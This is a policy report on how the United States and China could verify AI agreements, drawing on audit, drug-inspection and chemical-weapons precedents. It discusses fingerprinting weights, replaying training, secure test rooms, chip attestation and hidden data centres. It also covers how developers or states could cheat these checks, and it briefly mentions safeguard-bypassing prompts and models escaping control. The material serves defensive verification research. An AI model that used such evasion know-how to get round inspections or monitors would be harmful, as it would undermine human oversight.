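Honest answers could also give away a lab's methods. An auditor who answers truthfully mostly reveals facts about one client, but an AI researcher knows methods that would work at any lab, and might need only a sentence to explain one that saves a competitor months of work. A slow link wouldn't stop such a short explanation from getting out. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed subject, but then the interviewers would probably miss any problem the negotiators had not foreseen.

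AI may also reduce the number of witnesses, because fewer people will know about each project if models do more of the research. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would also know about the violation.

### Passing findings to a government

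The SEC wanted information from the PCAOB so that it could enforce securities law. A government that received the findings of an AI inspection might also use them in ways the host would consider hostile. If the inspectors found a prompt that bypassed a model's safeguards, or learned which kinds of computer the model was good at breaking into, that government's hackers could use the knowledge.

One safeguard is to limit the information that leaves the inspection. Harack and colleagues describe an assessor who examines the material in isolation and sends out a single bit, yes or no, for each judgment. They also consider signalling the verdict with flags that observers could see from far outside the building.

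A bare "no" would protect the developer's secrets but leave the inspecting government unable to judge how serious the violation was or to convince its allies. Some detail would add very little data. Twenty test results, each on a five-point scale, contain 20 × log₂5, or about 46 bits, compared with 8 trillion bits in the weights. The two states would therefore argue about the content of the findings, and they would need to agree in advance what each test may reveal.

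States could also give the inspections to a third party. Baker and colleagues think a host would trust such an inspector more, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack access to a major power's intelligence. They suggest a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. The United States accepted no such arrangement in 2022 and insisted on the PCAOB's right to share everything with the SEC. Of the four commitments, a state with a leading AI lab would probably resist this one most.

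### Recording a fingerprint

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a model without releasing it. The simplest uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program called a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the file, or feasibly make a different file with the same string.

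When a model finished training, the developer would run a program that computes a string of characters, called a fingerprint, from the model's weights. The developer would give the inspector this fingerprint the same day. If a dispute arose a year later, the developer would load the stored weights onto a secured computer and rerun the program. If the two strings matched, that would show the stored weights were the original ones.

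This partly solves the problem of evidence. The inspector can leave the weights with the developer and keep only the fingerprint, as long as the agreement requires the developer to store the weights. If the developer deletes them or won't produce them, the inspecting state can treat that as a violation in itself. American auditing rules similarly forbid auditors to delete anything from a finished audit file.

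Hash functions are mature technology, and much of the internet's security already depends on them. Harack and colleagues suggest using several at once in case one proves flawed. But the method works only if the developer fingerprinted the right file. The fingerprint cannot show that the company's customers, or its own internal agents, were using that model. Changing a single parameter also changes the whole fingerprint, so a nearly identical copy would look like an unrelated model. Recognising near-copies when a developer is trying to disguise them is a separate and harder problem.

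### Re-running part of the training

A fingerprint cannot show how a developer made a model. To check that, an inspector could repeat some of the training:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspector a fingerprint of each saved copy, or checkpoint.
2. After training, the inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
3. For each one, the developer loads the earlier checkpoint, the code and the data onto a computer that both sides trust.
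4. The computer repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a training run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 50 of them. If the inspector checks 60, the chance of catching at least one false interval is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

But a developer might falsify only one interval, for example to join the records of two different training runs. The chance of catching that is 6 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that need little computation and cover every interval, such as a search for sudden jumps in the weights.

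Repeating the training also takes a lot of computing. If the original run used 10,000 chips for 100 days, repeating 60 of its 1,000 intervals would take one chip 60,000 days. A trusted computer with 1,000 similar chips would need two months. More chips would shorten this, because the computer can check different intervals at the same time.

Even an honest repeat of training may not match the original exactly, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small numerical differences when it repeats blocks of training inside a protected processor. The inspector must set a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences but too narrow for a cheat to exploit.

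A dishonest developer could also write code that appears to train a model but loads weights prepared earlier. To make this harder, Baker and colleagues recommend random starting weights and a random order for the training data. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data supposedly used just before it was saved. As of 2025, researchers had run only limited experiments on these defences. Randomising the data order can't work if the model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

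Newer work covers some later stages of training. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee replays parts of a model's post-training, the adjustment that follows the main training run. The method is for a model's owner who hires an outside company to do the post-training. The owner publishes the training plan beforehand, so they know what the company was supposed to do. A foreign inspector would have to work from the developer's plan and judge whether the plan itself was meant to deceive.

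*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a related method that could show which model a company is running. The company commits to a record of the model's calculation, then reveals a few entries for checking. This can expose a substitute model that behaves very differently from the promised one, though perhaps not one that differs only slightly. The method applies to answering questions with a finished model, not to training. An inspector could use it to check whether a lab was running the model it had submitted for testing.

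These methods are promising research prototypes. Nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a state with a strong reason to cheat and months to prepare.

### Tests on a jointly controlled computer

To repeat training or test secret weights, the two sides need a computer that neither can secretly manipulate. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre on neutral ground that both states inspect and guard. The developer would load its encrypted weights, and the inspecting state would load its tests. Each side could read the program that runs the tests, but not the other's data. The system would release only the agreed results and then delete the rest. Keeping the tests secret would stop the developer from training its model to pass them.

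Baker and colleagues describe a smaller version in which the inspecting side supplies and operates the computer while the host controls the room around it. This would let each side guard against the cheating it fears most. The host, for example, could block radio signals and check people for storage devices as they leave.

Human experts could work in the same room. Harack and colleagues point to Microsoft and Huawei, which have let governments examine their source code under tight controls. This is a closer precedent than the audit inspections, because source code, like model weights, is a valuable product. But the experts' memories can't be wiped as a computer's can, so they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies for some years or, in extreme cases, live in isolation. Harack and colleagues consider isolation unworkable in most situations.

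AI systems might eventually do the experts' job, since an operator could erase their memory afterwards. The inspecting state would then have to show that its AI auditor was honest, and the host would have to trust it with the weights.

Baker and colleagues report that UK AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, on a small pilot of confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging, but the parties cooperated voluntarily. A neutral data centre for rival states is still a proposal, and the host country could seize the building.

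The method also depends on good tests. MIRI says that in 2026 AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A secure room can protect the weights and prevent cheating, but a model with a dangerous ability will still pass if the experts don't know how to bring that ability out.

### Chips that report on their own use

A developer's chips could produce some of the evidence. Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area and signs a statement of which program ran there. Another feature, secure boot, prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Baker and colleagues describe how the two could create a certificate for each large job, recording the model, data and code involved. A counter on the chip would reveal any missing certificates.

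Commercial services are moving in this direction. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that lets outsiders check which model and software it has approved for use, and a technical approach Anthropic has published. *Beyond Training* (2026), published five months later, found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service for running their models. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic has described a design but doesn't yet offer it to customers. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement for protected processing within two or three years.

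Protection that satisfies a business customer may fail against a government that owns the building and can take the chips apart. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security component with a laptop in 2020. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related security features from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers often can't fix hardware flaws after sale. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million leading chips, roughly what Nvidia was estimated to have shipped to data centres in 2023, could cost $120 billion.

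Each side would also have to trust the other's suppliers. An American inspector would worry about certificates from a Huawei chip, and a Chinese lab might suspect that a new reporting feature on an Nvidia chip was designed for spying. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the complete structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

They are more hopeful about separate devices attached to the network, which can use simpler chips that both sides can examine. They think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design and install, whereas new features on AI chips would take years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only an outline of one such device, a gateway that captures the data entering and leaving a group of chips so that the developer can later show it ran no undeclared work.

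Recording the traffic inside a data centre is harder. At the speeds Baker and colleagues consider, one monitoring device would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less, so it would have to save only random samples. Power meters are simpler but give a much less precise measure of how much training has taken place, because the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

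Little money had gone into these devices by 2025. Baker and colleagues found grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of them, with a further $2 million to $10 million expected for a broader range of hardware. It is also unclear what to build. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by developers of verification tools, asks companies and governments which claims they most need to check. Amodo has an interest in attracting customers, but its question is reasonable, because a device that measures total computing won't show whether a lab carried out a safety test.

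### No auditor with a file

Independent accounting firms had already examined the Chinese companies and kept files, so the PCAOB did not have to examine the companies itself. No profession has yet built comparable files on AI developers. A developer's own staff usually run its safety tests, decide which results matter and write the report. An inspector who reads these records is relying on the company's account of itself, and can't ask an outside firm that saw the original evidence to fill any gaps.

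A law could require developers to hire independent auditors, but an auditor who started now would have no file on past models. The law would also have to specify what a complete file contained. Accountants have standard methods for confirming a bank balance, but experts still disagree about how to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Foreign inspectors might find the new auditors' files well organised but be unable to tell whether the tests were any good.

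Other companies hold part of the evidence. A cloud provider knows how many chips a developer rented and for how long, chip makers know what they shipped, and electricity suppliers know how much power a site uses. Baker and colleagues suggest checking these suppliers' records and questioning their employees. The records would help inspectors find large training runs, but they don't show what a model can do. They are also less independent if the developer owns its data centres or the state controls the suppliers.

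### Undeclared labs and hidden models

A company can't secretly sell shares on the New York Stock Exchange, so the PCAOB could calculate how much of the market its inspections covered. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because a state could run a lab that never publishes a model or seeks a foreign customer.

Ruling out a secret training run is much harder than confirming a declared one, because an inspector who sees every detail of one run still can't tell whether there is another in a different building. Harack and colleagues suggest counting the chips. If a country has a known number of chips and inspectors can account for nearly all of the chips' working time, little computing power is left for secret projects.

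Small errors in accounting for chips can still hide a large AI project. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors account for 99 percent of their use, the remaining 1 percent is equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough for a project to count as large under Baker and colleagues' definition. More efficient training methods would make that same amount of computing power more dangerous each year.

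The count could also be wrong. Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. This is easier when few companies can make the most advanced chips, as in 2025. But inspectors would also have to trace the chips already in use, and a state might secretly make its own.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* lists other ways to look for hidden data centres: satellite and heat images, patterns of electricity use, and informers. A large data centre is hard to hide from all of these, but a state could build underground or divide training among many smaller sites. Either approach would cost more and require more people to keep the secret.

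A government determined to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting a false training record but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, it would build the data centre, and improving the other checks would not raise its risk of discovery. Terms copied from the audit agreement would therefore work best for commercial labs with known products, and worst for a state project that its government intended to hide.

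### Are audit timetables too slow?

The PCAOB needed about 15 years to gain full access to mainland Chinese firms. Even then, it published its results about eight months after starting fieldwork in Hong Kong. In spring 2026, CAISI thought DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind the best public American models, so an AI inspection on the PCAOB's timetable could report that a model was dangerous after developers elsewhere had matched or surpassed it.

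An old audit can still be worth inspecting, since the audit firm probably uses the same methods and investors may still own the client's shares. Some inspections of an AI lab's past work would also be useful, because its security, testing habits and incident handling often outlast a particular model. Old weights can also remain dangerous because anyone with a copy can still run them.

But a late inspection can't enforce a rule that a model must pass certain tests before release. To enforce it, an inspector would need access while the developer was still preparing the model, with tests and a secure computer ready to use. If the two governments had to negotiate each visit, the developer would have to delay its product or release it unchecked, and commercial pressure would favour releasing it.

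But delay can make access easier to negotiate. Harack and colleagues list the time between an activity and its inspection as one of the terms states could bargain over. Weights that are a company's most valuable secret today may be worth much less in a year, when it has a better model. A state that refused to let inspectors examine its newest model might let them examine last year's. They could then check whether the developer had told the truth about the older model, which would give them some idea of how far to trust its statements about the new one.

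Developers could also start keeping evidence before any agreement exists, because saving checkpoints and recording their fingerprints requires storage but no foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues add that stored records might deter cheating even if nobody can analyse them properly yet, because later methods could reveal what a developer did. The PCAOB could examine older audits in 2022 because the firms had kept their files. Similarly, an AI inspector who gained access in 2030 could check a training run from 2026 only if the developer had saved the records from that run.

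## What could make a state admit AI inspectors?

Inspectors can't use secure test rooms or saved training records if the host government won't let them in. China opened its audit files when it stood to lose more from having its companies removed from US stock exchanges than from disclosure. Governments have also gained access for inspectors in other ways. Under US drug law, the United States can block imports from an individual foreign factory that refuses inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to have other members inspected.

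### Drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign factories that make medicines for Americans. Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator delays, limits or refuses an inspection. The FDA can then stop the drug at the border without testing it, even though there may be nothing wrong with it. The agency publishes a list of foreign factories that have refused inspection, including some Chinese ones.

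The rule followed a disaster in 2007 and 2008, when a contaminated ingredient from China got into heparin, a blood thinner. American officials linked the contamination to dozens of deaths. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the ingredient because its staff had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

This penalty works well when a factory's managers make their own decisions, because they can let the inspectors in and keep selling, and no other company suffers if they refuse. It works less well when the government is the obstacle, as in 2013, when China was holding up visas for additional FDA inspectors. The drug law covers only refusals by a factory's owner, operator or agent, so the visa delay didn't make any drugs legally adulterated. Joe Biden, then vice president, raised the matter in Beijing that December, and China agreed to let more inspectors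 in. Congress had already addressed this problem for food with a 2011 law, which keeps out food from a foreign plant if either its owner or its government turns inspectors away.

The FDA's access to Chinese plants has also been less revealing than it sounds, because the agency usually announced foreign visits weeks ahead and often relied on interpreters supplied by the plant. In 2025 it said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

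The FDA sometimes allows imports it would otherwise ban because American patients need the drugs. When it blocked products from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Hisun in 2015, it exempted several ingredients that patients might otherwise have gone without. A government whose hospitals and software companies had come to rely on a foreign AI model would be tempted to make similar exceptions.

An AI law could copy the drug rule by presuming a model unsafe if its developer refused an inspection. The EU's power to take models off its market is already fairly close to this. Such a law would work best on a developer that is free to accept an inspection and has paying customers abroad.

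### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies mainly on reciprocity. Many chemicals used to make pesticides, dyes or plastics can also be used to make weapons, so private plants that handle them must declare what they do and admit international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Before the pandemic, the inspectors made about 240 visits a year to industrial sites. American companies open their plants knowing that their Chinese and German competitors must do so too.

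A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse, but the treaty allows managed access. Under managed access, plant staff may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

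American law is more restrictive. Under the 1998 act that implements the treaty, the president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Senate also insisted that chemical samples collected in the country stay there. Critics pointed out that other governments could claim the same exceptions. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how other governments would react to an American refusal.

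The treaty also used some market pressure. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading certain chemicals with countries outside it. The American chemical industry's trade association supported ratification, and said its member companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Membership also has benefits. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* notes that the OPCW helps members with peaceful chemistry, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear power, and suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way.

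For AI, the American exception is the most discouraging part of this precedent. The US government would probably want a similar one for its leading labs, whose models its armed forces and intelligence agencies may use, and China would be unlikely to accept less for itself. Inspectors might then see many ordinary data centres but none of the ones they were worried about. The 2013 audit memorandum had a similar gap, because it required China to help only where Chinese law allowed.

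### Possible replacements for delisting

The threat of delisting worked on China because it was believable and the likely loss was large and avoidable. AI developers and their governments could face several other kinds of pressure.

| Pressure | Who is hurt | Can the target escape? | Do downloadable weights defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock listings | Shareholders and listed companies | Easily, through Hong Kong or private funding | Yes, publishing a model needs no listing |
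| Sales and public contracts | Customers, and developers that charge them | Yes, if it earns little abroad | Mostly |
| Chips and cloud computing | Developers, chip makers, data centre owners | Slowly, with smuggled or home-made chips | Not for training the next model |
| Certification of countries | All of a country's AI exporters | Only if enough big markets stay open | Partly, because products can hide a model's origin |

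### Stock listings

Few of the leading Chinese AI developers depend on a New York stock listing. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Baidu are listed in both New York and Hong Kong. Tencent is listed in Hong Kong, where Z.ai and MiniMax also listed in January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had no publicly traded shares at the start of that year.

Delisting would therefore apply only to Alibaba and Baidu, and both already have the kind of second listing that limited the harm to other companies in 2021. American shareholders would be the most exposed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation put US investors' holdings of US-listed Chinese shares at about $620 billion in 2025. It also warned that Chinese investors might retaliate by selling some of their $370 billion in American shares and $1.3 trillion in American bonds.

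Congress could instead threaten the American listings of all 286 Chinese companies the committee counted, unless China let inspectors into its AI labs. This would put much more at stake, though less than in 2021, because the companies' combined value had fallen to $1.09 trillion by March 2025. But it would be a bad idea, because if Congress attached a second, unrelated condition to the same listings, Chinese officials would reasonably expect a third, and might stop honouring the audit agreement as well.

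### Sales and government contracts

A ban on sales works only if developers have sales to lose. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that Chinese models were spreading because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

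Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States, and that one of them handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. It also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. If both companies switched models, the Chinese developers would lose some prestige and perhaps some future business, but no current income from either company.

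The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Models would be harder to find, because an engineer can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that does not disclose the model's origin. Replacing the model can then take months, so a ban would mainly burden American users.

Government contracts put even less pressure on Chinese labs. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That may be sensible for security, but it would give a developer a reason to admit inspectors only if doing so could end the ban.

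Exclusion has also failed to slow at least one developer. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the Entity List, a US blacklist that restricts American exports to the companies on it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American lab found in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest model, which anyone can download, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. The lab rated the model about as capable as an American one whose developer had judged it too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

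The committees see signs of change. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and developers that have been making heavy losses will want the revenue. The more they earn abroad, the more a foreign government can threaten to take away. But Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's best models, which would leave its developers with fewer foreign customers to lose.

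American labs are easier to put under this kind of pressure. They mostly keep their weights private and charge foreign customers for access, so losing access to a large market would cost them substantial revenue. A ministry in another country could also write inspection rights into its own contracts with a lab, without waiting for new legislation. The lab would be free to sign, although the US government might tell it not to give foreigners access to its unreleased models.

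### Chips and cloud computing

Chinese developers still need foreign computing power, most of which depends on American designs. The House Select Committee on China argued in another 2026 investigation that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment, foreign cloud services and capabilities taken from American models. This assessment comes from an advocate of tighter controls, but the evidence of dependence is good. In January 2026 the United States began licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, and reports suggest that more than 400,000 could go to leading Chinese AI companies.

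Chinese companies also rented chips they could not buy. According to the same committee, ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a local cloud provider, and Alibaba was reportedly training Qwen models in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

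Inspection could be a condition of a licence. A Chinese developer that wanted to rent 36,000 chips might have to let inspectors check how it used them. If the chips were in Malaysia, the inspectors would need Malaysia's consent to visit them, not China's. Beijing could still forbid the developer to hand over its records, but it could not bar inspectors from the site.

The November rule may have the opposite effect if the Commerce Department refuses the licences outright. Chinese developers would then have to train more of their models at home, where only Beijing can admit an inspector.

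Export controls have helped American inspectors get into China before. The Commerce Department makes "end-use checks" to see whether American technology has gone where the buyer said it would, and China had been blocking many of them. In October 2022 the department announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, the company would go on a list that makes it harder to buy American goods, and after another 60 days it could go on the much harsher Entity List. By December the Chinese commerce ministry had allowed enough checks for more than 20 Chinese companies to get off the first list. That same month, the PCAOB announced that it had complete access to Chinese auditors.

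The checks were modest, since an official can confirm that a machine is in the right building without learning what it is calculating. An AI inspection would be worth little under the terms that a congressional letter describes for visits to check chipmaking equipment. The letter, quoted by the House Select Committee on China, says these visits still need China's advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange, and happen under the escort of Chinese security staff.

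How long the pressure lasts depends on how quickly China can make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares two American policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers. Under the tighter one, the United States stops H200 exports and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access. For each policy, *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates what the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies would be. The last column below is calculated from these estimates, assuming that American computing power is the same under both policies.

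| China's own chip production | US lead in 2030, looser policy | US lead in 2030, tighter policy | Computing power China loses under the tighter policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak growth | 5 times | 17 times | 71% |
| Strong growth | 3 times | 5 times | 40% |

The loss in the first row is:

1 − 5/17 ≈ 71%

A 40 percent loss is serious even with strong Chinese production, so chips could remain a strong source of pressure for several years. But if that pressure were used, Nvidia would lose sales, data centres in Southeast Asia would lose tenants, and China might retaliate.

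Downloadable weights weaken this pressure but do not remove it. Once thousands of people have copied a model, they can run it on their own chips, whatever Washington does. But the developer still needs a great deal of computing power to train the next model, which is the one inspectors would most like to see before its release.

### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its own AI developers adequately and show that it enforced the rules. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them chips. The idea comes from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies assess whether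 governments meet common standards.

Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, regulators also judged whole jurisdictions, but certification would threaten far more trade. A car maker could lose export sales because its government had failed to supervise an unrelated AI lab. The car maker would then have a reason to lobby for inspection, as American chemical companies lobbied for the chemical weapons treaty.

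The foreign assessors would mainly examine the national regulator, whose own staff would inspect the labs. Governments might find this much easier to accept than foreigners in a data centre. But the arrangement resembles China's old demand that the Americans rely on Chinese inspections of auditors, and a certifying body would have to visit at least some labs itself to find out whether the national inspectors were competent.

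Certification also works only if most of the big markets join. If only Europe and a few allies took part, an uncertified country could sell elsewhere and perhaps set up its own club with weaker standards. China already promotes its own ideas about AI governance at the United Nations. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes this as a threat to American interests.

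Customs officers would also have trouble, because they can ask where a car was made but can't see which AI model helped design its brakes. If a company like Airbnb can run a renamed Qwen, an exporter in a certified country could do the same. The ban on chip exports would be easier to enforce, and would probably provide most of the pressure on a state to admit inspectors.

### Would the United States open its own labs?

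This report has so far considered only China as the host. A reciprocal agreement would also send Chinese or international inspectors to California, and American officials have shown little interest in that. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), days after the two governments had agreed to discuss it.

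American companies have been more open to the idea, in general terms. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Neither statement included an offer to let Chinese officials into the companies' facilities.

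According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others argue that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too. They use this to argue for tighter chip controls, but it is also a reason for verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of training and check compliance partly by tracking chips. An American government that wanted such a limit would find it hard to demand checks on developers in China while refusing them at home.

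The two countries would gain different things from mutual inspections. China would gain access to labs whose best models it can't otherwise examine closely, while the United States can already download the main models of many Chinese developers. American negotiators would therefore care more about training records and unreleased models. The House committees accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy capabilities from American models, and training records could help show whether this is true. A developer that had done this would have another reason to keep inspectors out.

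### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials often talk about international cooperation on AI and about sovereignty. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respecting other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI to them. This is consistent with China's view of American officials collecting evidence on its territory, though supplying AI is a different matter from inspection.

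Chinese scholars have gone further. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists called for research into ways for states to verify one another's claims about AI safety. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), whose Chinese co-authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, considers how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each could check. It covers methods based on oversight, proofs and computing infrastructure, but says that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with officials and companies.

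Papers like this are useful because Chinese experts helped write them and they give diplomats a starting point, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept. China's financial regulators wanted an audit deal for years before the rest of the state allowed one.

### Where the talks stand

The current talks began when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the two countries' rivalry over chips, markets and military uses leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to worries about access, verification and security.

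In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Xi then visited Washington, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for incidents. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would also involve sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

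After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would also be one of the hardest promises to check. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain very difficult to verify even after five years of serious effort.

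These announcements deal with steps a government can take without letting anyone in, and none mentions inspection. Such steps may be the right place to start. Harack and colleagues think states can already verify some agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, if the sender accepts that the other side might misuse what it learns. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests exchanging methods for testing whether models can discover new pathogens or escape human control. If American and Chinese testers learned to run the same test and get the same result, they would have solved one problem that joint inspectors would face later.

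An incident channel could also show how honest each side is willing to be. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers and Beijing reported it within a day, Washington would have some reason to trust Beijing's next report. It would have less reason to trust Beijing if Beijing stayed silent.

### Does pressure open doors or speed separation?

The case for pressure rests on what happened in 2022. Within a few months, China let American inspectors into its audit files and stopped blocking many export checks, each time after the United States had set a deadline and a penalty for missing it. Years of milder requests and the mutual promises in the 2013 memorandum had not been enough.

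People who think pressure speeds separation can point out that the most sensitive state-owned companies left New York around the time of the same agreement, and that many others now raise their money in Hong Kong. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and others argue that tighter chip controls push China towards self-reliance when the United States could keep it dependent on American computing power. Chinese officials have acted as if they consider that dependence dangerous. In 2025 they summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The House Select Committee on China quotes Wei Shaojun, a leader of the Chinese chip industry's association, as saying that China imports chips "to catch up better".

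Both views are probably right, over different periods. Pressure works while the target needs what it might lose, but each use gives the target another reason to find a substitute. China could replace a New York listing with a Hong Kong one in months. It has been trying to replace American chips for years, without success so far, so chips are the best remaining source of pressure, although their influence is shrinking.

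The form of the pressure matters as much as its strength. Under the delisting law, China could keep its listings by allowing inspections. Most American measures on AI offer no similar way to keep access, because their purpose is to keep chips away from Chinese developers or Chinese models away from American users. A developer that expects to lose access whatever it does has no reason to open its records. Slowing China down is a defensible goal, but once a government has cut a developer off, it can no longer use the threat of doing so to obtain inspections.

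The alternative would be to let Chinese developers rent or buy a limited number of advanced chips and to inspect the data centres where the chips run. This would speed up a rival, as hawks would object, but it would also give inspectors a known place to look and China a reason to keep letting them in. For now, nobody seems to be bargaining over it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks when Bessent proposed the incident alerts in September.
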